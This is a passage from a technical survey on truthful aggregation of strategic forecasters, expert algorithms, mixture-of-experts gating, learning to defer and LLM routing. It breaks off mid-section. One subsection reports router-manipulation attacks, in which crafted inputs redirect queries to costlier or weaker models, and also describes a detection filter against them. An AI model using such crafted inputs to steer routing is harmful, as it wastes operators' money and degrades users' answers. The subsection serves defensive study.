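Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) showed in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that ordinary exponential weighting is nearly truthful for planners if its learning rate is low. With squared error and a learning rate η below ¼, any report more than 4η from an expert's belief is strictly worse for that expert than some other report, whatever the rivals do. The theorem doesn't cover the overstating example, because its learning rate of 5 is twenty times the limit.

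For K = 1,000 experts and T = 10,000 rounds, the recommended rate is 0.0083, so no sensible expert misreports by more than 3.3 percentage points. The aggregator's regret relative to the best expert's true beliefs is at most 2√(10T ln K), or 1,662 in this example. The theorem holds however experts value future rounds, even if their priorities change over time. But it assumes that they consider the events independent and don't revise their beliefs after seeing one another's forecasts.

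The first exactly truthful algorithm for planners with a proven regret bound came from Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. Before each forecast, it runs a lottery over the whole record:

1. For every past round, it picks one expert at random.
2. It gives that expert a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × the expert's loss in that round.
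3. It follows the expert with the fewest points, breaking ties at random.

An expert's chance of a penalty is linear in its loss, so reporting honestly minimises that chance. The regret grows as √(TK) log T, compared with √(T ln K) when experts are known to be honest. In the running example, these are 3,162 and 263, ignoring constants and the logarithm of T. The regret is higher because each round's lottery uses only one expert's loss. Drawing points separately for every expert would use more information, but Komiyama and colleagues prove that this breaks truthfulness even with two experts and two rounds. They conjecture that every exactly truthful algorithm for planners has regret of at least order √(TK).

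Their proof also needs *belief independence*, meaning that an expert believes the outcome and the rivals' forecasts in one round reveal nothing about other rounds. Suppose an expert gives the first event an 80% chance and its rival says 90%. The expert thinks that if the event happens, the rival has a good model and will win whatever the expert reported. If it doesn't happen, the rival's model is bad and the expert could win. The first forecast then matters only if the event doesn't happen, so the expert does best by reporting close to 0%. Belief independence fails for elections, because a polling error in one race usually appears in others too.

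### When the aggregator sees only one forecast per round

A forecasting agency may be able to pay only one expert to research each question. It then learns only that expert's loss, which is called *bandit feedback*. Freeman and colleagues adapted WSU to this case with an algorithm called WSU-UX, which estimates each expert's loss. For the selected expert, the estimate is the observed loss divided by the probability of selecting that expert. For everyone else, it is zero. These estimates are correct on average, but they can be huge for an expert the algorithm rarely selects, so WSU-UX limits their size by giving every expert a minimum chance of selection.

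They proved that its regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), whereas algorithms for honest experts achieve √T. Over a million rounds, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and the number of experts. Mortazavi and colleagues showed that the algorithm can't avoid the higher rate with any parameters in the range that Freeman and colleagues allowed. In their main construction, one of two experts is wrong for the first 1% of rounds and right afterwards, while the other does the opposite. The first expert is better overall, but its weight becomes so small in the early rounds that its estimated losses vary wildly. Selecting experts at random more often reduces this variation but wastes rounds on the worse expert, and a lower learning rate slows the recovery of the better expert's weight.

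The problem is specific to WSU-UX, and other truthful algorithms avoid it. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) first multiplies the selected expert's loss by 1 − η/(probability of selection). This factor doesn't depend on the expert's report, so the update remains linear in the loss and truthful, but the regret falls to order √(TK ln K). The paper also gives an algorithm that uses the observed losses directly, without dividing by the selection probability, and another that removes the logarithm from the regret bound. So when experts look only one round ahead, learning from bandit feedback is no harder than it is with honest experts, apart from constants.

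For planners, Komiyama and colleagues run their penalty lottery only in rounds where they select an expert at random. With ten experts and a million rounds, this is about 2% of rounds. The algorithm's regret grows as T^(2/3), and it is unclear whether any truthful algorithm can do better. Seeing one extra randomly chosen forecast per round would return the rate to √(TK) log T.

| Algorithm | Experts care about | Forecasts seen | Truthfulness | Regret, ignoring constants |
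|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSU | Next round | All | Exact | √(T ln K) |
| Slow exponential weighting | Any future rounds | All | Approximate | √(T ln K) |
| Penalty lottery | Any future rounds | All | Exact | √(TK) log T |
| WSU-UX | Next round | One | Exact | T^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3) |
| Corrected WSU-UX | Next round | One | Exact | √(TK ln K) |
| Penalty lottery on random rounds | Any future rounds | One | Exact | T^(2/3) K^(1/3) log T |

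### Choosing several experts at once

An aggregator may want to select a panel of m experts. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* first considers running WSU with a separate weight for every possible panel. This method is truthful, and its regret grows as √(mT ln(K/m)), but choosing 10 experts out of 100 would require 17 trillion weights.

A method that needs less computation adds random noise to each expert's total loss and selects the m experts with the lowest results. It is approximately truthful for experts who look one round ahead if the noise follows a Laplace distribution, but not if the noise is Gaussian, because the two distributions have different tails. With Laplace noise, a given improvement in an expert's total loss can multiply the expert's chance of selection by only a limited factor, however far behind the expert is. With Gaussian noise, that factor keeps growing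 as the expert falls behind, so an extreme forecast that turns out to be right becomes increasingly valuable.

These methods suit a panel whose value is the average of its members' performance. If the panel needs only one good forecast, the paper instead uses a separate truthful algorithm to fill each place. This guarantees a total value of at least 63% of the best fixed panel's, minus a regret term.

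### Winner-take-all contests

Many forecasting contests give the prize to whoever has the best total score, which can reward contestants for misreporting their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it expects a 20% chance of winning. Reporting more than 90% raises that to 80%, because the first forecaster then wins if the event happens. The winner of a 2017 contest on college basketball reasoned in this way, building a model of the other contestants' likely entries and choosing forecasts to maximise the chance of a prize.

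Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can always make honesty better than every other report, a property called strict truthfulness. Ten yes-or-no events, for example, have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. Once the rivals' forecasts are fixed, a forecaster's report determines only which of these combinations make the forecaster win, so there are finitely many sets of winning combinations. Since there are infinitely many possible reports, some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster whose belief matches one of these reports has no reason to prefer it to another that wins in the same cases.

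A lottery avoids this. For a single event with n forecasters, theirs gives forecaster i the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Sᵢ − the average score of the others),

where Sᵢ is one minus the squared error. In the example, the first forecaster expects to win with probability 50.5% if it is honest and 49.9% if it reports 91%. Only the probability of winning matters, so its attitude to risk makes no difference.

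The lottery favours good forecasters only slightly. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This is strictly truthful under belief independence, but it may take a very large number of events to find a good forecaster.

The basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. Suppose the organisers want a 95% chance of choosing someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. The bounds of Frongillo and colleagues guarantee this with about 1,800 events if everyone is honest and the best score wins. They guarantee it with 196,000 events for slow exponential weighting and 2.3 million for the lotteries. These figures are upper limits on the number of events needed, which may be much smaller.

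*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best forecaster in a traditional contest can gain by *hedging*, or moving its forecasts towards its rivals', even when there are many events. This disproved a common belief that many events make contestants honest. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 60% chance, one forecaster knows this, and the only rival always says 50%. The informed forecaster wins if more than 55 events happen when it reports 60%, but needs only 53 when it reports 55%. Hedging raises its chance of winning from about 85% to 94%.

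The theorem covers any number of events. Suppose the informed forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of happening. If there are at least 32 events and the uninformed rivals report nearly honestly, reporting 70% beats any nearly honest report. Weaker contestants have an incentive to make their forecasts more extreme, because this makes their scores more variable. With a single event and two contestants, the uninformed one does best by reporting 0% or 100% at random.

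Monroe and colleagues also found conditions under which two contestants are approximately truthful. Each must think they could win and be unsure enough about the outcomes and the other's forecasts. These conditions are harder to meet in long contests, where differences in skill become obvious.

### What changes when experts may stay silent

WSU, slow exponential weighting, the penalty lottery, the panel methods and the contest lotteries all need a forecast from every expert in every round. The bandit algorithms need a forecast only from the expert they select.

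A simple way to allow silence is to announce a default forecast, such as the baseline's, and enter it for anyone who stays silent. Silence is then a report of the default, so the truthfulness proofs carry over under their original assumptions about beliefs. Under an exactly truthful algorithm, an expert can't gain by staying silent unless it agrees with the default. Under slow exponential weighting, silence is a bad choice whenever the expert's belief is more than 4η from the default.

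But this treats silence as a forecast, so Joe would again lose weight on the magician's even flips. The regret bounds would still hold over all rounds, but they would no longer limit an expert's regret over just the rounds when it is awake.

The "go with the rest" convention has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. WSU can leave the sleepers' weights unchanged and compare each awake specialist's loss with the weighted average loss of the awake specialists only. The proof by Freeman and colleagues then shows that the awake-round regret is at most ln K/η + ηn for a specialist awake on n rounds. With 1,000 specialists and η tuned for 10,000 rounds, this limit is 276 for a specialist awake on 500 rounds. That is a weak guarantee, because the largest possible loss on those rounds is 500.

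Specialists remain truthful under this version if they know who else is awake and look only one round ahead. If they don't know who is awake, they can gain by misreporting because others may be silent. In the "smoke alarm" pair, the second forecaster speaks only when its coin lands heads. When the first has seen heads, it believes the event has a 70% chance. If the second is silent, the first is alone, so its weight can't change whatever it reports. Its report affects its weight only when the second speaks, and then the event has a 90% chance. The first therefore does best by always reporting 90%. When the second is silent, the aggregator repeats that 90%, although the true chance is 50%.

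A baseline predictor removes most of this distortion. If the baseline has half the weight and the two forecasters have a quarter each, the first forecaster's best report is about 71%. The aggregator can remove the remaining distortion by having forecasters declare whether they will give a forecast before it collects any.

Specialists that report truthfully may still stay silent when they have something to add. Under this version of WSU, a specialist gains by speaking only if it expects a lower loss than the average loss of the other awake specialists. A specialist with a weak but independent clue would therefore stay silent when the others are better informed, even if the clue would improve the combined forecast.

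Planners can also gain by choosing when to stay silent. Suppose a contest between two people treats a skipped event as if the skipper had matched the rival's score. Whoever is ahead can then win for certain by skipping every remaining event. If each event instead has a lottery among only those who answer, anyone who answers alone gets the point regardless of accuracy. Using a default forecast in the lottery contests prevents both strategies but gives up the specialist guarantee. The proofs here leave open whether one algorithm can keep awake-round regret low while giving planners no incentive to misreport their beliefs or choose strategically when to answer.

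## Experiments with learned gates and model routers

A gate learns from examples which predictors suit each input, instead of weighting them by their past accuracy. It can pick up patterns that nobody thought to build a specialist for, but most of the evidence that gates work comes from experiments rather than proofs.

### The original mixture of experts

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) trained several small neural networks, the experts, together with a gate that reads the same input and gives each expert a weight. The gate computes a score xᵢ for each expert, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

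pᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

Earlier systems trained the weighted average of the outputs to match the correct answer. Each expert then had to cancel whatever error the others left, so a change to one expert changed the task of all the rest, and many experts ended up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues treated the weights as probabilities instead. The gate picks one expert at random, and the correct answer d should fall in a bell curve around that expert's output oᵢ. Training minimises the log loss of this mixture, which apart from a constant is

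E = −ln Σᵢ pᵢ e^(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²).

Each expert's credit for a case is its share of that sum:

hᵢ = pᵢ e^(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²) / Σⱼ pⱼ e^(−½‖d − oⱼ‖²).

SBayes makes the same calculation when it updates a specialist's weight. A mixture of experts uses the result to train both the gate and the experts. Training moves the gate's score for expert i in proportion to hᵢ − pᵢ, and moves the expert's output in proportion to hᵢ(d − oᵢ). Because the score depends on the input, an expert that predicts well on a foggy morning gains weight mainly on similar mornings.

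Suppose two experts have equal weights, and their outputs miss the correct answer by 1 and 2. Their credits are 82% and 18%, so the gate shifts towards the first expert. The first expert also gets the larger correction, 0.82 × 1 = 0.82 compared with 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. If training instead minimised the average squared error of the randomly chosen expert, the worse expert would get twice the correction of the better one, and the two would specialise more slowly.

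The first test was to distinguish four vowels spoken by 75 people. The mixtures classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as ordinary networks, but needed only about half as many passes through the data. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three of the experts ended up with weights close to zero. On a harder task with ten vowels, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) reports an error rate on new speakers of 15.1% for a mixture, compared with 23.3% for a single network.

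### Sparse layers in language models

In the 1991 design, every expert processes every case, so doubling the number of experts roughly doubles the computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, had the gate keep only the k highest-scoring experts for each input and apply softmax to those. The layer's output is then

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts,

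where Eᵢ(x) is an expert's output and the weights gᵢ add up to one. The computation depends mainly on k, however many experts there are. With four experts active per input, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than one with only four. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so this is a reduction of about 0.27 nats per word.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021) simplified the routing and trained models with up to a trillion parameters. Current models use many small experts. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), Kimi K2 has 384 routed experts and uses eight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Only 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active at a time. GPT-OSS-120B uses four experts out of 128.

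### Routing collapse and load balancing

A gate can come to send most cases to a few experts and leave the others almost untrained, which researchers call *routing collapse*. Suppose, for example, that two identical experts start untrained, and random starting values lead the gate to send 55% of cases to expert A and the rest to expert B. An expert's loss is e^(−n/100) after training on n cases. After each batch of 100 cases, the gate raises its log odds of choosing A by ten times the amount by which B's loss exceeds A's.

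| Batch | Cases sent to A | Cases sent to B | A's loss afterwards | B's loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 69 | 31 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 93 | 7 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

B was as capable as A, but it now gets no cases and can't improve, even on kinds of cases it might have handled well. Shazeer and colleagues observed this "self-reinforcing" imbalance in their own models. *Robust Experts* (2025) traces it to random starting weights and random batches of data, which favour some experts before training begins. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) describes a related chicken-and-egg problem. At the start, the gate can't determine which part caused an improvement, and the parts can't specialise because the cases they get keep changing.

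The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use of the experts. Shazeer and colleagues add up each expert's gate weights over a batch and penalise the squared coefficient of variation of these totals, which is their variance divided by their squared mean. The penalty is multiplied by a constant that the designers choose. If the totals match the case counts in the example, the penalty before this scaling rises from 0.01 in the first batch to 0.74 in the third and 1 in the fourth. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the version now in common use, which multiplies each expert's share of tokens by the average probability the gate gave that expert, and adds up the products.

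The load-balancing penalty can interfere with learning. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared two versions of a model that differed only in how they balanced the load. In normal training, the gate's weights for an expert come to match what that expert has learned. The penalty disrupted this match. The other version preserved the match. It balances the load by adjusting a bias in the selection rule and sends no balancing signal through the gate's training.

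Li points out that spreading cases evenly across experts makes the hardware efficient but doesn't show that the experts have specialised usefully. If 90% of cases are of one kind, equal use forces most experts to work on that kind. A balanced gate's weights are therefore set partly to keep the hardware efficient and aren't a pure measure of competence.

### How gated experts differ from specialists

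Like a specialist algorithm, top-k selection rescales the weights of the active predictors to add up to one. But in a sparse layer, the gate alone determines which experts are active, and an expert can't abstain on an unfamiliar input.

Each expert outputs a list of numbers for later layers to process, not a forecast, so it has no log loss of its own and awake-round regret against it is undefined. The experts also change as they train together, whereas a regret bound takes the specialists' forecasts as given.

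So it is unclear what it would mean for such an expert to exploit the routing. Carl had a side bet, but an expert gets no separate reward for being selected, because training adjusts every expert and the gate to reduce one shared loss. Routing collapse is a fault in training, and a damaged expert can cause harm wherever the gate gives it a large weight, but neither requires a motive. Motives matter when people control part of the system, since someone may write inputs to steer the gate, or own one of several separate models and tune it to win more traffic.

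### Learning to defer

In *learning to defer*, a classifier either answers a case itself or hands it to one of several experts, who may be people or other models. The aim is to minimise the system's error rate plus any fees for the experts. Each answer counts as 0 if it's right and 1 if it's wrong, so gradient descent can't minimise the error rate directly and needs a smooth substitute.

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, treat "defer to expert j" as an extra label alongside the ordinary ones. If the system gives each label a softmax share q, the loss on a case is

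−ln q(correct label) − Σ ln q(defer to j), summed over the experts j that got the case right.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best possible deferral decisions. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves bounds for a family of such losses. The bounds limit how far the deferral loss can be from the best achievable with a given class of models, based on how close the substitute loss is to its minimum.

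The softmax version has a calibration problem. Its estimate of the probability that expert j is right is

qⱼ / (1 − Σₖ qₖ),

where the sum covers the deferral labels of all the experts. Suppose two experts are right 80% and 60% of the time. The ideal deferral shares are 33.3% and 25%, which leaves 41.7% for the ordinary labels and gives the correct estimates. If the system mistakenly gives the second expert a share of 35%, only 31.7% is left for the ordinary labels. The estimate for the first expert then becomes 33.3/31.7, or 105%, although nothing about that expert has changed. Verma and colleagues prove that a version with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert doesn't spread errors in this way, though in practice they found trade-offs between the two.

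### Why the decision to escalate needs calibrated estimates

Many systems try a small model first and escalate to a large one if the small model is likely to fail. *R2V Agent* (2026) derives the cheapest rule, which is to escalate when the probability of failure is at least

(cost of large model − cost of small model) / cost of a failure.

If the large model costs 6 cents, the small model costs 1 cent and a failure costs 20 cents, the threshold for switching to the large model is a 25% probability that the small one fails. If the true probability is 40% but the router estimates 15%, it keeps the small model, at an expected cost of 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9 cents instead of the large model's 6. The extra cost cannot exceed the cost of a failure times the error in the estimate, which is 5 cents here.

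A language model's raw uncertainty doesn't give the probability that its answer is wrong, so *UCCI* (2026) estimates that probability from past answers. It computes an uncertainty score from the gaps between the small model's two most probable next tokens, fits an increasing function that maps the score to the observed error rate, and then chooses the escalation threshold.

Choosing the model with the highest estimated chance of answering correctly creates another bias. Suppose ten models each have a 70% chance of answering correctly, and the router's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates averages 77.7%, so the router overstates the chosen model's chances even though its estimates across all ten models are right on average. Its calibration therefore needs to be measured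 on the answers it selects.

*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) measured the calibration of combined answers. It uses a planned sequence of calls to different models to classify a text, and compares the resulting probabilities with those from majority voting, where a label's probability is the share of calls that give it. At every budget, the average calibration error of the planned sequences was at most 2.1 percentage points on six tasks and at most 5.2 on a seventh. For majority voting, it ranged from 4.8 to 24.6. The planning method didn't directly optimise calibration. These were classification tasks with labelled examples, so the result may not carry over to open-ended questions.

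A router can also select several models instead of relying on one. *RACER* (2026) selects the smallest set it can while controlling the risk of misrouting. Verma and colleagues use a similar method to choose which experts to consult. Both methods then need a way to combine the answers.

### How well routers choose among models

A router sends a whole query to one of several separate language models, usually before any of them has tried to answer it. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on a common set of models and questions. One part of the test used 20 small models and 15 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, code and logic. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies:

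| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.1% |
| Best model for each question, in hindsight | 91.6% |

The best routers achieved about three quarters of the gain possible from knowing which dataset a question came from, but little of the much larger gain possible from knowing which model would answer each question correctly. On the 12% of test questions that at most three models got right, Avengers and EmbedLLM chose a correct model only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random choice.

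The hindsight figure of 91.6% may be too high a target because it counts lucky guesses. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked this on a different benchmark by sampling ten answers from each model and using the majority result. Hindsight accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so random variation between samples explains little of the gap on that benchmark.

Lu and colleagues tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. The best set-ups scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below what choosing the best model for each question in hindsight would have achieved. A simple nearest-neighbour method, which finds similar past questions and uses the model that did best on them, was consistently among the best. Two routers could choose different models for up to 70% of the questions, but their gains and losses nearly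 cancelled out.

They suggest that routers mainly learn which models are strong in general. Increasing the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 questions, using a larger network to read the questions and training the whole router together raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average, but the routers were still 13.3 points below the hindsight choice. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router part of each model's attempt, which could reveal difficulties that aren't apparent from the question. A specialist that decides when to answer can already use this information.

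### When random choice is as good as a router

Beating the best single model is a fairly easy test if the aim is to save money. Another baseline is to send a random share of queries to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. A useful router should be more accurate than this baseline at the same cost.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs, 2026) applied this test to six commercial routers in 14 settings, using 800 questions. The random baseline chose between Gemini 3.7 Flash and the more expensive Claude Opus 5. All 14 settings were less accurate than random choice at the same cost, by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference was within the margin of error in one setting, which used a router fitted to the researchers' own training data. No router beat random choice even when the choice was limited to models available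 to that router.

One reason is that the routers barely responded to difficulty, but sending the hardest questions to the strongest model isn't the best policy either. Wang and colleagues use 1/(1 + e^(d − θ)) as the chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty d. For models with abilities of 2 and 0, the stronger one's advantage is 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1, but only 4 points at a difficulty of 5, where both usually fail, and at −3, where both usually succeed.

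They built their own router to respond to difficulty, and it didn't beat random choice either. They conclude that a router can gain little once the choice is narrowed to two or three cost-efficient models. Li and colleagues had found larger savings among 13 large models, where the best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. But they compared the router with always using GPT-5, which is easier to beat than a well-chosen random mixture.

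### Unfamiliar questions and new models

A router can fail badly when questions differ from its training data. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) left out one family of questions at a time, such as mathematics problems from one source, and trained routers on the rest. For two benchmarks, the table shows accuracy or answer quality minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty levels.

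| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours by meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Family weighting by meaning | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Nearest neighbours by hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Family weighting by hidden state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

When the router compared questions by meaning, nearest neighbours did no better than the best single model. Around 80% of the 100 nearest training questions came from one family, and that family was rarely the best predictor of which models would do well. Family weighting instead estimates how much a question resembles each training family and uses those estimates as weights to average the models' results.

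The methods in the last two rows compare questions by their effect on the internal state of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it reads them. This picks up features such as the required answer format, which can matter more than the topic. Li and colleagues found that how questions were represented made little difference, but they compared only representations of meaning, and only on familiar datasets.

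Other tests of routers on unfamiliar data give mixed results. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three unfamiliar tasks. RouterDC scored 44.6% and GraphRouter 52.5%, while always using the largest model scored 64.5%. The paper's own router scored 66.1%, although it was trained only on the results of the models it chose. In *VL-RouterBench* (2025), which covers questions about images, one router's overall score fell only from 73.3 to 68.9 on datasets left out of training.

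Routers can also collapse onto one model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of one set of 3,000 instructions. All three versions of the router almost always chose it, so they were right 79.3% of the time without distinguishing between the instructions. On medical exam questions, the router's accuracy was 39.2%, compared with about 83.3% for the best choice in hindsight. Unlike the collapse of a sparse layer, router collapse doesn't make the other models any worse, so a better router could still use them.

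A router has no information about a new model until someone measures the model's performance. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) proposes a router that learns from average results on clusters of similar questions, because results on single questions are noisy. Adding a model means recalculating these averages and updating the router. *R2-Router* (2026) describes an earlier method that takes less work, which profiles a new model by its errors on a fixed set of questions. The paper's own version also predicts quality at different answer lengths. After the pool grew from six models to 11, this version scored 0.623 on a measure of quality across costs, compared with 0.590 for the earlier method.

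### Inputs crafted to change the router's choice

A user or an intermediary can change which model a router selects by changing the input. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open-source routers that choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. On a set of easy questions, crafted inputs moved 86–100% of the questions meant for the weak model to the strong one, which wastes money. Moving questions to the weak model was harder, succeeding less than 60% of the time in most tests, but it reduced answer quality.

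The attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time when all four routers voted on which model to use, because the same inputs misled several routers at once.

RerouteGuard is a separate filter that learns to recognize manipulated queries and blocks them before they reach the router. Its detection accuracy was 99–100% in every test, its average false-positive rate was below 2.5%, and it reduced the success of the original attacks to zero. It took about 0.009 seconds per query. On a separate set of genuinely complex questions, which look more like manipulated ones, its accuracy was 96%.

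Zhang and colleagues then let attackers adapt to the filter. Attackers who could see only the filter's and router's scores still failed, but those with full access to the router's internals succeeded 26–32% of the time. The filter's training data included the kinds of attack used in the tests, so its near-perfect detection rates may not hold for new kinds.

Specialists that wake in response to an input have a similar weakness. Anyone who writes an article can wake the sports specialist by adding the word "goalkeeper". In SBayes, a baseline predictor limits the total harm from such manipulation, provided the aggregator learns the outcomes. A router that picks a single model has no comparable limit.

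### Gates compared with specialist algorithms

A gate needs many labelled examples before it is useful. The larger training set of Lu and colleagues required nine models to answer each of 302,371 questions, which is about 2.7 million answers. SBayes can start with no labelled examples and learn as outcomes arrive, but someone first has to define the specialists.

Its guarantees are also weaker when each answer is either right or wrong. For the 20 models and 15 datasets in *LLMRouterBench*, with about 765 questions per dataset, we could run a separate expert algorithm for each dataset that picks a model at random according to its current weights. With the best learning rate, the bound for losses between 0 and 1 guarantees an expected accuracy within 4.4 percentage points of the best model for each dataset. That gives about 68.7% overall, barely above the best single model and below the top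 routers. With 100 times as many questions, the gap would shrink to 0.44 points and the guaranteed accuracy would rise to 72.7%, higher than any of the routers achieved.

But the algorithm would have to run all 20 models on every question to update its weights, whereas a router runs only one. Algorithms for bandit feedback avoid running every model but learn more slowly. A system that defers to people also has to learn from incomplete feedback. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system learns how accurate its experts are from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases.

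Specialist algorithms adapt to change better than trained gates do. If a company replaces one of its models with a worse version, a specialist algorithm starts lowering that model's weight as soon as it makes more mistakes, while a trained gate keeps sending it questions until someone retrains the gate. The abstention trick also lets a new model join without a track record, although its weight can grow only if its answers are accurate.

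The two approaches differ most in their provable guarantees. Awake-round regret bounds hold for any sequence of questions, including one that suddenly changes topic. The theorems on learning to defer assume that future cases resemble the training data, an assumption that fails on an unfamiliar family of questions. Sparse layers in language models have neither kind of guarantee.

A router can also serve as one predictor within an expert algorithm. Suppose the algorithm chooses between the router's answer and the largest model's, then learns which were right. Over 10,000 questions, its expected accuracy would be at most 0.6 percentage points below the better of the two. GraphRouter was 12 points below the largest model on the unfamiliar tasks, so this would have prevented most of that loss. But getting both answers every time costs more than using the largest model alone, so the router would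 no longer save money. Checking only a random sample of questions would cost less, but the algorithm would take longer to detect that the router was failing.

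## Experiments that pay models to say when they are competent

A model may have evidence about its own competence that no router has, such as a private document that answers the question. But an owner who earns more when the model has more influence has a reason to exaggerate the model's confidence score. Two systems from 2026 try to penalize exaggeration. In WALLA, each model stakes something on its forecast, and the stakes become the weights in the combined forecast. A model abstains by staking nothing. In EA-RAM, model owners bid for each question in an auction.

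### The classic wagering rule

In 2008, Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, introduced *weighted-score wagering*. After the outcome, participant i gets a net payout of

πᵢ = wᵢ (sᵢ − s̄),

where wᵢ is the participant's stake, sᵢ is its score under a proper rule (higher is better), and s̄ is the stake-weighted average of everyone's scores. The examples below use one minus the squared error as the score. The payouts always add up to zero, so the operator needs no money of its own. The WSU update of Freeman and colleagues uses the same formula, but there the algorithm sets the stakes.

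*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) points out two weaknesses of the classic rule when participants choose their own stakes. The first is that the best stake is either nothing or the maximum. Suppose the others have staked $10 in total and a forecaster expects to score 0.1 above their average. Its expected payout is 9 cents if it stakes $1, 50 cents if it stakes $10, and 91 cents if it stakes $100. Because the expected payout keeps rising with the stake, a forecaster with a tiny advantage stakes the maximum, just like one with a huge advantage.

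The second weakness is that the proof of truthfulness assumes "immutable" beliefs, which other people's actions wouldn't change. The payout also equals

wᵢ × (others' stakes / all stakes) × (own score − others' average score),

and the fraction in the middle can carry information. In the two-coin example, suppose the first forecaster has seen heads, so it believes the event has a 70% chance, and it stakes $1. The second stakes $9 if its own coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. The fraction is then 0.9 when the event has a 90% chance and 0.5 when it has a 50% chance. The first forecaster's payout depends more on the rounds when the event is likely, so its best report is 76%.

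### How WALLA sets stakes

WALLA changes the payout to

πᵢ = wᵢ (sᵢ − b₋ᵢ − c wᵢ).

Here b₋ᵢ is a *leave-one-out baseline*, a score that depends only on the other participants' forecasts and stakes, and c is a positive constant that the operator chooses.

A participant's forecast affects only sᵢ, so with any positive stake the participant does best by maximising its expected score. Under a proper score, it does that by reporting truthfully. This holds whatever the others do and however their information is related to the participant's own. In the two-coin example, the first forecaster's best report is again 70%.

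For the stake, let A be the participant's expected advantage, sᵢ − b₋ᵢ. The expected payout is wA − cw², which is highest at

w = A/(2c), or zero if A is not positive.

With c = ½ and stakes in dollars, a participant with an expected advantage of 0.2 does best by staking 20 cents, which gains 2 cents on average. Staking 10 cents would gain an average of 1.5 cents, and staking 40 cents would gain nothing on average. Two specialists with advantages of 0.3 and 0.1 get 75% and 25% of the weight.

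But a forecaster that knows nothing doesn't automatically abstain. On the magician's odd flips, Joe says 60% and Carl says 50%. If Carl is sure that the coin is fair and Joe is mistaken, he expects a squared error of 0.25 for himself and 0.26 for Joe, so he stakes on his advantage of 0.01. Joe sees the same advantage for himself, so the pooled forecast is 55%, as if Carl couldn't abstain. Carl stakes nothing only if he thinks Joe's forecasts contain information that his own lack. He would have to learn that from experience, as the models in WALLA do from past payouts.

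### Two versions with different flaws

WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the others' scores as the baseline. WALLA II first averages the others' forecasts and then scores the average.

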